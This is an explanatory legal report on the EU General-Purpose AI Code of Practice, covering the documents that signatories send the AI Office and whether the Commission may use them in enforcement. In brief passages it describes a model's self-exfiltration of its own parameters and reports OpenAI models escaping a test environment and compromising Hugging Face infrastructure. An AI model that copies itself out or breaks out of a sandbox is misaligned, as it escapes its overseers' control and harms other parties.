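# Enforcement use of information supplied under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

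## What is the Code of Practice, and who enforces the law behind it?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that supply large AI models in the European Union. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 to help those companies comply with the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. A company that signs the whole Code agrees, among other things, to send the Commission's AI Office documents about the risks of its most advanced models and to report to the office when something goes seriously wrong with one. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has also enforced the AI Act against the same companies, and the Commission can fine them. This raises the legal question of whether the Commission may use what a company supplied under the Code to open a case against it, prove an infringement or set a fine.

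### Which models the law covers

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. This definition contains no numerical criterion, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), hereafter the Guidelines, provide one. The Guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has committed to basing its enforcement on them.

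As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate text or speech, or images or video from a written prompt. That is roughly the computation needed to train a model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on a large amount of data. This threshold is only a guide. A model that can only transcribe speech is outside the definition even if its training took ten times as much computation, and a smaller model can still qualify if its abilities are unusually wide. The Commission also treats everything a provider develops from one large initial training run as the same model, so a later update does not count as a new model.

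The provider is the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The company can be based in any country, but one based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing the model on the market.

Providers have extra duties for a smaller group of models that pose "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm that is specific to the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold for counting as general-purpose. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its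 capabilities or impact are equivalent.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their computing budgets in advance, so the notification can fall due before training has finished. The provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but it must supply the evidence and cannot rely on its own safeguards as the reason. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Because the law requires this notification, the Commission learns of such models from their providers whether or not they have signed the Code.

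### What Articles 53 and 55 require

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must also give information to the companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties under certain conditions, unless the model poses systemic risk.

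Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model fail or misbehave), and assess and reduce the systemic risks the models may create. They must also track serious incidents, report them to the AI Office, and protect the models and the hardware they run on against attack.

The Act states these duties briefly and in general terms. Article 55 requires a provider to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks without specifying how often, by what method or to what standard. The Code is meant to supply those details.

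### How the Code came about

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code with contributions from more than a thousand stakeholders, according to the European Commission's press release of 10 July 2025. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted that they went through three drafts and missed the expected date of May 2025. The final version came out 23 days before the duties it explains began to apply.

The Code of Practice has three chapters, and a provider may sign only some of them. The Transparency chapter contains a standard form for the documentation that Article 53 requires. The Copyright chapter covers the copyright policy. Both address all providers. The Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few companies with systemic-risk models, and the most revealing documents come from it. In the Framework, a signatory sets out how it manages systemic risk across its models. In the Model Report,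 it applies that method to one of them.

On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, found the Code adequate as a voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* records that decision and reports twelve commitments across the Code's chapters. A provider may therefore cite the Code when it has to show that it complies. The finding does not create a presumption of conformity, a rule that anyone who follows a standard is presumed to comply with the law unless someone shows otherwise.

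Signing the Code is voluntary, and the Code creates no legal obligations. Its text, as quoted by Paul, Weiss, describes it as guidance for meeting existing obligations "without creating new ones". A signatory that misses a commitment therefore breaks the law only if it also fails to meet a legal obligation, such as those in Article 55, which apply whether or not a provider has signed.

In the Guidelines, the European Commission still expects companies that don't sign the Code to report the measures they have taken. It suggests that they compare those measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. It also warns them that they may receive more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

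### Who has signed

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were on the first list of signatories. In September 2026, the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, and the European developers Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. The other twelve are Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Almawave, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. At least two small firms, Re-AuditIA and Virtuo Turing, were on the version that the European Commission (2025) generated on 4 August 2025 but are no longer listed. The Commission's list does not include a reason for the change.

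xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter in 2025, and that was still its position in September 2026. It must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. For the question of enforcement use the partial signature matters little, because the chapter xAI did sign is the one with the Frameworks and Model Reports.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and it was still not listed as a signatory in September 2026. In the summer of 2026, *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026) reported that Meta had accepted a separate European code, the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content. That code covers labelling deepfakes and other synthetic material, has more than 180 signatories, and contains nothing on systemic risk. Meta remains bound by Articles 53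 and 55 like any other provider.

The list also makes the group of companies that owe the AI Office a Model Report look larger than it is. Many of the 21 signatories are small firms. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing, a company without a systemic-risk model may also sign the Safety and Security chapter if it specifies which of its models it will treat as systemic-risk models. Few companies have a systemic-risk model and therefore owe a report. Most of them have signed, according to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026).

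### The AI Office's double role

The AI Office is part of the Commission and has no separate legal existence. The AI Act provides that its references to the AI Office must be read as references to the Commission. A company that emails its Model Report to the AI Office has therefore legally given it to the Commission. No second authority has to request the document before a case can begin, so there is no handover that someone could object to.

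Only the Commission can enforce the duties of model providers, and it has entrusted this work to the AI Office. National authorities enforce other parts of the Act, mostly those on AI systems, the finished products that people use. In practice, the AI Office collects the documents and investigates, and the Commission decides whether to fine. Under Article 101, only the Commission can fine a provider for an intentional or negligent infringement, by up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 (the "Procedural Regulation") sets out the detailed arrangements for model evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine.

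The AI Office had no formal enforcement powers before August 2026. It received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them, informal exchanges about how they assess and reduce risk. It also chairs the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories that works on applying the Code consistently. This work continued after the formal powers took effect. The European Commission called the dialogues "a first tool of choice" and said the AI Office would continue and, if anything, intensify them. If the dialogues are not sufficient, the AI Office may demand documents, examine a model itself, require safeguards or have a model withdrawn from the market, and the Commission may impose a fine.

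The officials who hear a company explain a weakness in its testing may therefore work for the same office that later investigates that weakness. The Commission openly presents dialogue and formal powers as successive stages in dealing with one provider, but it does not say in that answer whether material from the dialogue may serve as evidence when it uses those powers.

### The dates, and what the AI Omnibus changed

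| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |
| 18 July 2025 | The Commission issues the Guidelines |
| 1 August 2025 | The Commission and the AI Board find the Code adequate |
| 2 August 2025 | Articles 53 and 55 begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The powers to investigate, order measures and fine begin to apply |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |

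The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus, amended the AI Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026. It delays the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices, until December 2027 or August 2028. It does not change any of the dates in the table for model providers. The Omnibus rewrites parts of Articles 111 and 113, which contain the Act's timetable, but not the passages on general-purpose models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini likewise advised its clients that enforcement would still start on 2 August 2026.

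Two other changes do affect these companies. The Commission now assesses a code's adequacy alone, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion. Previously, the AI Office and the Board both made the assessment. The Commission also can no longer approve a code by a legal act and so give it general validity across the Union, because, according to the preamble, codes of practice have "limited legal effect".

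The second change gives the AI Office exclusive charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model or a sister company's, and of systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the powers that come with this, including on-site inspections. These powers apply to systems but not to models, so if a company offers both a model and a chatbot built on it, the same office now oversees them under two sets of procedural rules.

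### Use against the supplier and disclosure to others

Article 78 of the AI Act covers the confidentiality of documents that companies give to the authorities. In the Guidelines, the European Commission also undertakes to protect trade secrets, intellectual property and public security when it handles the information it obtains. These rules govern disclosure, meaning whether a rival, a journalist or another authority can see a document.

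Enforcement use means that the Commission relies on the document itself against the company that supplied it. Suppose a provider admits in its Model Report that it skipped a planned test before release. A duty of confidentiality would stop the AI Office from publishing the admission or passing it to a competitor, but it would not by itself stop the AI Office from citing the admission in a case against the provider. To prevent that, the provider would need a use restriction, which is a rule that bars an authority from using certain information against the party that supplied it.

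EU legislators sometimes set explicit limits on how information may be used. The AI Omnibus, for example, allows the AI Office to use what it collects under its new powers over AI systems only for the purposes of the AI Act. Its preamble adds that information obtained under the AI Act may be used to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, only if the company agrees, and vice versa. These limits restrict the use of information in cases under other laws, but they would not stop the AI Office from using information obtained under the AI Act to fine a company under that same Act.

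## What do signatories give the AI Office, and when?

A signatory with a systemic-risk model sends the AI Office a notification that the model exists, a Framework covering the whole company, a Model Report on that model and, after a serious incident, a series of incident reports. It sends these without being asked and keeps technical records that the AI Office can request. The AI Act itself requires the notification, the incident reports and most of the technical records, so these requirements also apply to companies that have not signed the Code. Only signatories commit to a Framework and a Model Report, which contain the most detailed account of what a company knows about the dangers of its model.

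Article 52 of the Act governs the notification. The terms for the Framework, the Model Report and the incident reports are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025). The terms for general model documentation are in the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025).

| Document | When the AI Office receives it | Redaction | How long the provider keeps it | Source of the duty |
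|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 52 notification | Unprompted, within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that the model will reach it | No provision | No period set | AI Act |
| Framework and its updates | Unprompted, within five business days of internal approval | None | No period set | Code |
| Model Report | Unprompted, by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later under conditions | Only where national security law requires it | No period set | Code |
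| Model Report updates | Unprompted, within five business days of internal approval | Only where national security law requires it | No period set | Code |
| Serious incident reports | Unprompted: first report within 2 to 15 days, then every four weeks, final report within 60 days of resolution | Only to comply with other EU law | Five years | AI Act for the duty to report, Code for deadlines and contents |
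| Technical descriptions under the Safety and Security chapter | On request | No provision | Ten years after the model goes on the market | AI Act |
| Records of risk decisions under the same chapter | On request | No provision | No period set | Code |
| Model documentation under the Transparency chapter | On request, within the period the request sets | No provision | Ten years after the model goes on the market | AI Act |

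### The notification

In its Guidelines, the European Commission expects an Article 52 notification to give the provider's estimate of training compute to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and to describe how the provider arrived at it. The estimate should be accurate to within 30%. A provider that disputes the systemic-risk classification should also include its actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises it to add details such as the model's architecture, number of parameters and training techniques.

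The date of the notification may matter more to an enforcer than its contents. Providers are supposed to estimate their compute before the main training run begins, so a provider's planning documents could show that it knew it would cross the threshold months before it notified. Failing to notify is itself an infringement, and the Commission can then designate the model on its own initiative and fine the provider.

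Under the Code, a signatory must also have approved its Framework no later than four weeks after the notification and at least two weeks before it places the model on the market.

### The Framework

A Framework describes, at a high level, both the measures a signatory has in place and those it has only planned. The signatory must define risk tiers, which are measurable levels of dangerous capability, and outline the safeguards it would need at each one. It must also estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier any of its models has reached, and give the assumptions behind the estimate. The Framework also covers the points in development at which the signatory will run quick evaluations, and any process by which outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to go ahead with a model.

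The AI Office can compare the company's later conduct with these plans. For example, a Framework might provide for a quick evaluation each time training compute doubles, while the records for a new model show two doublings with no evaluation between them. An official could notice this without technical expertise, but the Commission would still have to show that departing from the company's own plan breached Article 55.

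The Framework must also set out who in the company is responsible for systemic risk. The Code separates managing a risk from overseeing, monitoring and auditing that work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) contains a detailed checklist for this allocation. Knowing which executive was supposed to be watching a particular risk would help an investigator, because the Commission can fine only intentional or negligent infringements.

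The deadline for sending the Framework runs from the day it is "confirmed", meaning it has received the approvals the company's own governance rules require. The AI Office therefore receives the company's official position, which the company could not easily dismiss later as the view of one team.

Signatories must send the AI Office their Framework and its updates, but the Code does not require them to send a more revealing document, the Framework assessment. A signatory must carry out this assessment at least every 12 months after placing a model on the market, and sooner if it has reason to doubt that the Framework is adequate or that staff are following it. The assessment includes any instances in which the company departed from its Framework since the last assessment, with the reasons. Officials may learn some of its contents from the changelog that comes with each update, which explains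 how and why the Framework changed. They would have to request the rest.

### The Model Report

The main part of the Model Report is a detailed justification of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The signatory must also state the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate this justification and describe how it decided to proceed. For example, a company might write that its model is safe to release as long as a filter blocks almost all requests for help with dangerous pathogens. If users later find an easy way around the filter, the AI Office already has a signed-off statement that the case for release depended on the filter working.

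The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with an account of how the company ran and scored the tests. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Officials can use these samples to check whether the raw results support the company's interpretation.

Skipped or hurried tests are likely to show in the report. A signatory that used no independent external evaluator has to justify this, and the Code accepts only two grounds: the model is no riskier than a reference model that already counts as safe, or the signatory searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not appoint one. The report also covers the access and resources that evaluators received. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations, so a signatory that reports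 five days of testing will probably have to explain why.

The signatory must also describe the limits of its safety measures. It compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities, which gives the AI Office the signatory's own estimate of how much those safeguards reduce the risk. If it has departed from any security measure listed in the Code, it must explain how its alternative achieves the same purpose.

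The report also includes a high-level description of how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, and a specification of how the model is meant to behave. The specification includes the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions a model receives before a user writes anything. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* compares this specification to documents that some developers already publish, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. After an incident, an investigator could use the specification to establish whether the model did what its developer intended.

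Gaps in a report are harder to interpret than admissions. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risks, and that their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. If one company's report lacks a test that appears in a competitor's, the company may have skipped the test or covered the same risk in another way. The AI Office would usually have to ask the company about the omission before treating it as evidence. Small and medium-sized companies may also give less detail to fit their capacity.

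A signatory can delay the full report by up to 15 business days, but only if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith. The signatory must still send an interim report without delay. This contains the justification for release, but the evaluation data may come later.

### Updates to the Model Report

A signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification has been materially undermined. The Code's examples include a serious incident, a change in the model's abilities, new research suggesting that the original tests were inaccurate, and a near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The Code does not require a separate report for a near miss, so an update may be the only way the AI Office learns of one.

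The company has "a reasonable amount of time" to complete the update after it becomes aware of the problem. If it is deliberately changing a model already on the market, it must finish the new risk assessment and the update before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, the company will release a more capable one within a month, or the model is no riskier than a safe reference model.

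Each updated report has a version number, a date and a changelog that gives the reasons for the change. Over time, these updates form a record of what the company knew and when. If the company attributes a June revision to a near miss in February, the AI Office can ask why it took four months, and whether the company kept the model on sale in the meantime while relying on a justification it no longer believed.

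### What counts as a serious incident

The AI Act defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems and not for the models inside them. In paragraph 103 of the Guidelines, the European Commission adapts the definition. For a general-purpose model, it means any incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
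- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Commission also includes serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", even if none of these harms follows. Such breaches include cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of the model's parameters. Under the Code's glossary, it is exfiltration whether an outsider steals the parameters from secure storage or the model copies them out by itself. Anyone who has the parameters can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so the loss counts as serious even before anyone misuses them.

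An accident during internal testing can meet the definition of a serious incident even if the model is not on sale, because recital 115 of the Act refers to serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model" (European Union, 2024).

It is less clear how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on incident reporting, issued in September 2025, covers high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes the duty of model providers. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, about a security incident on which OpenAI filed no formal report, described the law as not entirely clear on this point. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident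 Reporting*, argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

The Code covers any serious cybersecurity breach that the signatory's model directly or indirectly led to, which plainly includes a break-in at another company. The phrase in the Guidelines could be read more narrowly, to mean only a breach of the provider's own defences.

### The incident reports

The duty to report serious incidents in Article 55(1)(c) has no deadline in days. The European Union requires only that providers report them, with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Code supplies a deadline for the first report, depending on the harm:

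- two days for disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations

The deadline for the first report runs from the day the signatory knows, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved in the incident. The Code allows for exceptional circumstances. While the incident remains unresolved, the signatory reports again at least every four weeks. It must send the final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. An incident is resolved once the signatory has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to deal with the related risks.

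If a company learned on 1 March that someone had stolen a model's parameters, it would have to submit a first report by 6 March and, if it submitted that report on 6 March, another by 3 April. If it resolved the incident on 20 April, the final report would be due by 19 June.

The first report covers the incident's dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement. It also covers what the company has done or intends to do, and any action it recommends to the authorities. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause, including any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. It must also describe patterns from the company's monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as earlier near misses. If the company doesn't yet have some of this information, it must record that.

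The final report comes closer to a finding of fault than anything else a signatory submits. A company that describes a failed safeguard and three earlier near misses has given the AI Office most of the facts it needs to argue that the company did not adequately mitigate a known risk. The report does not have to give the date on which the company became aware of its model's involvement in the incident, although every deadline depends on that date. In many cases, the date will still be clear from the chain of events the report describes.

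A signatory that reports stolen parameters on the seventh day has missed the Code's five-day deadline, but the legal test is whether the delay was "undue". The same test applies to non-signatories, which have no fixed deadline to plan around.

### Is a report an admission of fault?

Under recital (j) of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The chapter contains no similar statement about the Framework or the Model Report.

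The sentence covers only the act of reporting, so the AI Office could not argue that filing a report proves a company broke the law. It doesn't address the facts in the report, such as an account of a safeguard that staff had switched off. It is also in a recital, where the signatories recognise certain principles, and the Commission makes no commitment in it.

The Commission has also published a template for these reports. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) dates it to 4 November 2025 and describes it as a way to demonstrate compliance with Article 55(1)(c), with fields that match the Code's list. act legal's commentary on the template, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, says the Commission gives the same assurance, that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law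 firm added that it "remains to be seen" whether this principle will hold in practice, and compared it to EU data protection law, under which a company that notifies the authorities of a data breach is not automatically penalised. On that comparison, a company that reports an incident could still be penalised.

### Records the AI Office has to request

A provider that has signed the Transparency chapter must have documentation covering the items in Section 1 of the Act's Annex XI by the time it places a model on the market. These include the model's architecture and number of parameters, its training process and main design choices, the origin of its training data, and the computing power and energy it used.

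A signatory gives the AI Office the documentation required by the Transparency chapter only on request, and in its most up-to-date form. It also keeps earlier versions for ten years after the model goes on the market, so an investigator could ask for those and see what the company changed after a problem came to light. Under the chapter, signatories keep the documentation "as evidence of compliance" and protect it from unintended alterations, so a company that signed can hardly claim it didn't expect the AI Office to use these records to judge its compliance.

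Signatories with systemic-risk models keep a second set of records under Measure 10.1 of the Safety and Security chapter. Part of this set describes in detail the model's architecture, its integration into products, its evaluations and its safety measures. The rest covers the company's key decisions on systemic risk and its reasons for choosing one method over another. The company need not keep this second part in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the first formal requests date from 24 August 2026, three weeks after the enforcement powers took effect.

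### What the AI Office receives only because a company signed

Much of what a Model Report contains would be available to the AI Office without the Code. The technical descriptions under Measure 10.1 correspond to Section 2 of Annex XI, which lists the additional documentation the Act requires for systemic-risk models. Non-signatories must therefore also be able to produce their evaluation results and an account of their safety measures. Signing mainly affects timing, because the AI Office has this material when the model is released and doesn't need to ask for it.

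Other parts have no clear equivalent in the Act's documentation duties. They include the justification for release, the conditions under which that justification would fail, forecasts of when the company will reach the next risk tier, random samples from evaluations and dated changelogs. The European Commission expects non-signatories to report their measures too, but they can do so in a different form and leave these items out.

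The AI Office could still send a non-signatory a request for information asking why it considered its model safe to release. The non-signatory would write its answer after the event, probably with lawyers' help. A signatory has had to write down its reasons before or shortly after release, when it did not yet know which would turn out to be wrong.

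## Does following the Code create a presumption of conformity?

A provider may cite the Code to demonstrate that it complies with Articles 53 and 55, but following the Code does not create a presumption of conformity that the Commission must apply. The AI Act gives that presumption to providers that comply with harmonised standards, technical specifications that the European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. No such standard exists yet for general-purpose models, so no provider has the presumption, whether or not it has signed the Code.

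### What the Act provides

Article 53(4) sets a rule for the duties of all providers, and Article 55(2) applies the same rule to the extra duties that come with systemic risk. myctrl.tools' *Article 55.2* reproduces the wording of Article 55(2). Article 40 deals with standards and Article 56 with codes of practice.

| Provision | Rule on codes of practice | Rule on harmonised standards |
|---|---|---|
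| Articles 53(4) and 55(2) | A provider may rely on a code "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard is published | Compliance with a standard gives the provider a presumption of conformity, as far as the standard covers the duties |
| Article 40 | None | Conformity with a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal brings the presumption, and the Commission may request standards for general-purpose models |
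| Article 56 | The Commission assesses whether a code covers Articles 53 and 55, and monitors how well it works | None |

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) each deal with codes in one sentence and standards in the next, and only the sentence on standards contains the word "presumption". That sentence would add nothing if relying on a code already created a presumption of conformity.

EU legislators confirmed this reading in 2026, when they wrote in the preamble to the AI Omnibus that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A preamble cannot create rules, but courts use it to interpret them. The same passage cites Article 54(2), which is about providers' representatives in the EU, but the legislators evidently meant Article 55(2).

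The Commission takes the same view. Paragraph 100 of its Guidelines states that compliance with harmonised standards grants a presumption of conformity, "[a]s opposed to adherence to a code of practice". Its FAQ on standards calls the presumption "unique to harmonised standards". That is slightly too broad, because Article 41 attaches the same presumption to common specifications, which the Commission can adopt if it has requested a standard and the standards bodies do not deliver a satisfactory one in time.

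Following the Code does not create a presumption of conformity, which Articles 53(4) and 55(2) reserve for standards. The wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is therefore wrong to suggest that regulators in the EU will treat a company as compliant with the law simply because it follows the Code. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* more accurately advises that the Code does not provide legal certainty.

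### What a presumption would change

The European Commission explains that a presumption of conformity moves the burden of proof to public authorities. They have to start from the position that the company complies, but they can still prove otherwise.

Suppose a harmonised standard prescribed tests for the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon, and a provider ran all of them. The AI Office would have to show that the provider had still failed to assess that risk properly. If the same tests came from the Code, the provider could present them as evidence, but the AI Office could ask why they were sufficient for this model and reach its own view.

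A presumption of conformity makes less difference in a case that may end in a fine, because under the general principles of EU law an authority that alleges an infringement has to prove it either way. But a presumption would still make the Commission's task harder, because the Commission would have to explain why meeting a recognised standard was not enough. Against a signatory of the Code, it only has to prove that the company's conduct fell short of the Act.

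### The Code's stated objectives

The first objective listed at the start of the Code is to serve as a guide for demonstrating compliance, but the same objective states that "adherence to the Code does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces the text.

This sentence rules out treating adherence to the Code as conclusive evidence, which is evidence that nobody may contradict. It does not rule out a presumption of conformity, since an authority can rebut one. The Act excludes such a presumption. The sentence also leaves room for adherence to count as evidence of some weight, which is how CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* describes it.

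The Code's second objective includes "to enable the AI Office to assess compliance" by providers that rely on it. A signatory that objected to the AI Office judging it by its Model Report would therefore have to explain why it signed a document with that purpose. However, the objective does not mention fines, and assessing compliance can also end in advice or a request for changes.

### Who has to show what

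The European Commission describes the effects of "signing and implementing" a code, so a signature alone is not evidence of compliance, and a signatory has to show that it carried out the commitments. For signatories, the Commission says it will focus enforcement on monitoring whether they adhere to the Code. It also offers them increased trust and may treat implemented commitments as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine.

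In practice, the AI Office will first ask whether a signatory did what the Code describes. Much of the answer is in the signatory's own Framework and Model Reports. A report supports the signatory's claim to have followed the Code if it describes thorough testing, but undermines that claim if it reveals a missing test. A signatory that relies on its report to show compliance can hardly object if the AI Office also considers the unfavourable parts.

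A provider that does not adhere to the Code has to show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission then assesses. It may face more requests for information, and more requests for access to its models so that the AI Office can evaluate them. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the Commission did not specify a legal basis for expecting these providers to report their measures unprompted. A non-signatory could therefore argue that it may wait for a formal request before reporting anything beyond the notifications and incident reports the Act requires.

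A company can easily show that it met some commitments, such as a five-day deadline. Adherence is difficult to show when a commitment depends on judgement. For example, the Code requires a "state-of-the-art" Framework, "appropriate" safety mitigations and an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, and the AI Office may disagree with a company's claim that it met these requirements.

The meaning of some commitments is still being worked out. In October 2026, the European Commission published its report on how to interpret Commitment 8, which concerns responsibility for systemic risk within a company. According to the report, the measure on defining and allocating those responsibilities most needed clarification. The analysis uses the methods lawyers apply to legislation, considering the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and their purpose. A company that set up its risk management in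 good faith in 2025, without this analysis, may have arrangements that do not match it.

### What the adequacy assessment settled

In its August 2025 adequacy assessment under Article 56(6), the Commission examined whether the text of the Code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. The Commission concluded that it "adequately covers" them, according to CADE. The Commission did not examine whether any particular company was following the Code or whether any particular model was safe.

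The assessment still helps signatories because the Commission, having found the Code adequate, would find it awkward to argue that one of the Code's specific measures was too weak. If a signatory gave an external evaluator the Code's suggested minimum of 20 business days, the Commission would need a reason why that model required more. The assessment is much less useful where the Code only requires something "appropriate", because the Commission has never approved a particular way of meeting that requirement.

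CADE reports that the Commission can also reassess its finding that the Code is adequate, and that the AI Office is expected to coordinate updates to the Code at least every two years. New risks, technical developments or experience from enforcement may prompt changes. The Commission also noted that the Code has no formal key performance indicators (agreed measures of whether it is achieving its aims), but considered its reporting commitments adequate for now.

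Article 56(6) also requires the Commission and the AI Board to monitor how far participants achieve a code's objectives and contribute to the proper application of the Act. Signatories' reports may therefore influence the assessment of both the Code and the companies. If many Model Reports lacked detail, the Commission could conclude that the Code needed stricter terms.

Under Article 56(9), the Commission may adopt common rules for implementing Articles 53 and 55 if a code could not be finalised by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office considers it inadequate. According to the Guidelines, these rules would apply to all providers. The Omnibus left Article 56(9) unchanged. It is not entirely clear from the wording whether the 2025 date also limits the Commission's power to act if the Code is later found inadequate, but the more natural reading is that it does not.

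### What general validity would have meant

Until July 2026, Article 56(6) also allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and "give it a general validity within the Union". An implementing act is a binding legal act by which the Commission sets detailed rules under a law, in this case after a vote by a committee of member state representatives. The AI Omnibus deleted this power from Article 56(6), but the earlier text is still available on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

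General validity would not have created a presumption of conformity. The Act did not define general validity, and Articles 53(4) and 55(2) would still have reserved the presumption for harmonised standards. General validity probably would not have made the Code compulsory either, since the same articles allow a provider to comply by other means. It would mainly have given the Code formal legal approval throughout the EU, making it harder for the Commission to depart from the Code.

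The deletion left an inconsistency in the Act. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) require alternative proof from providers that do not adhere to an "approved" code, but the Commission no longer has a procedure for approving one. On a strict reading, signatories would also have to supply alternative proof, because the Commission has only found their code adequate. The preamble to the Omnibus firmly supports the opposite reading, stating that providers "should be able to rely" on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate. Signatories can therefore use the Code as they could before.

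### Can a company follow the Code and still infringe the Act?

A signatory can carry out every commitment in the Code's three chapters and still infringe the Act, for example by never publishing a summary of the content it used to train its model. Article 53(1)(d) requires that summary. The Transparency chapter covers points (a) and (b) of Article 53(1), and the Copyright chapter covers point (c), but none of the commitments in the Future of Life Institute's list covers point (d). The Commission has issued a separate template for the summary.

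Examples of a company following the Code but breaching the Act are harder to find among the duties that the Code does cover. If a company's safeguards are too weak to satisfy Article 55, they are probably not "appropriate" under the Code either, so the AI Office would conclude that the company had met neither. A company could still follow the Code and breach Article 55 if it met a specific figure in the Code but the risks of its model plainly called for more. Without a presumption of conformity, the company could not rely on the figure alone to show that it had complied.

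Following the Code does not protect a company under other laws either. The measures in the Copyright chapter concern the duty to have a copyright policy, and the chapter states that they do not affect compliance with copyright law itself. A provider with an exemplary copyright policy could still lose a case by an author whose work it copied unlawfully.

### Can a company break a commitment and still comply with the Act?

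A signatory can also break the Code without infringing the Act. For example, a signatory that sends its Framework to the AI Office three weeks after approving it has broken a commitment, because the Code allows five business days. But the Code creates no legal duties of its own, and Article 55 does not require providers to send the AI Office a Framework, so the delay is not in itself an infringement. If the company has properly assessed and reduced the risks of its models, it complies with the Act's requirement to do so.

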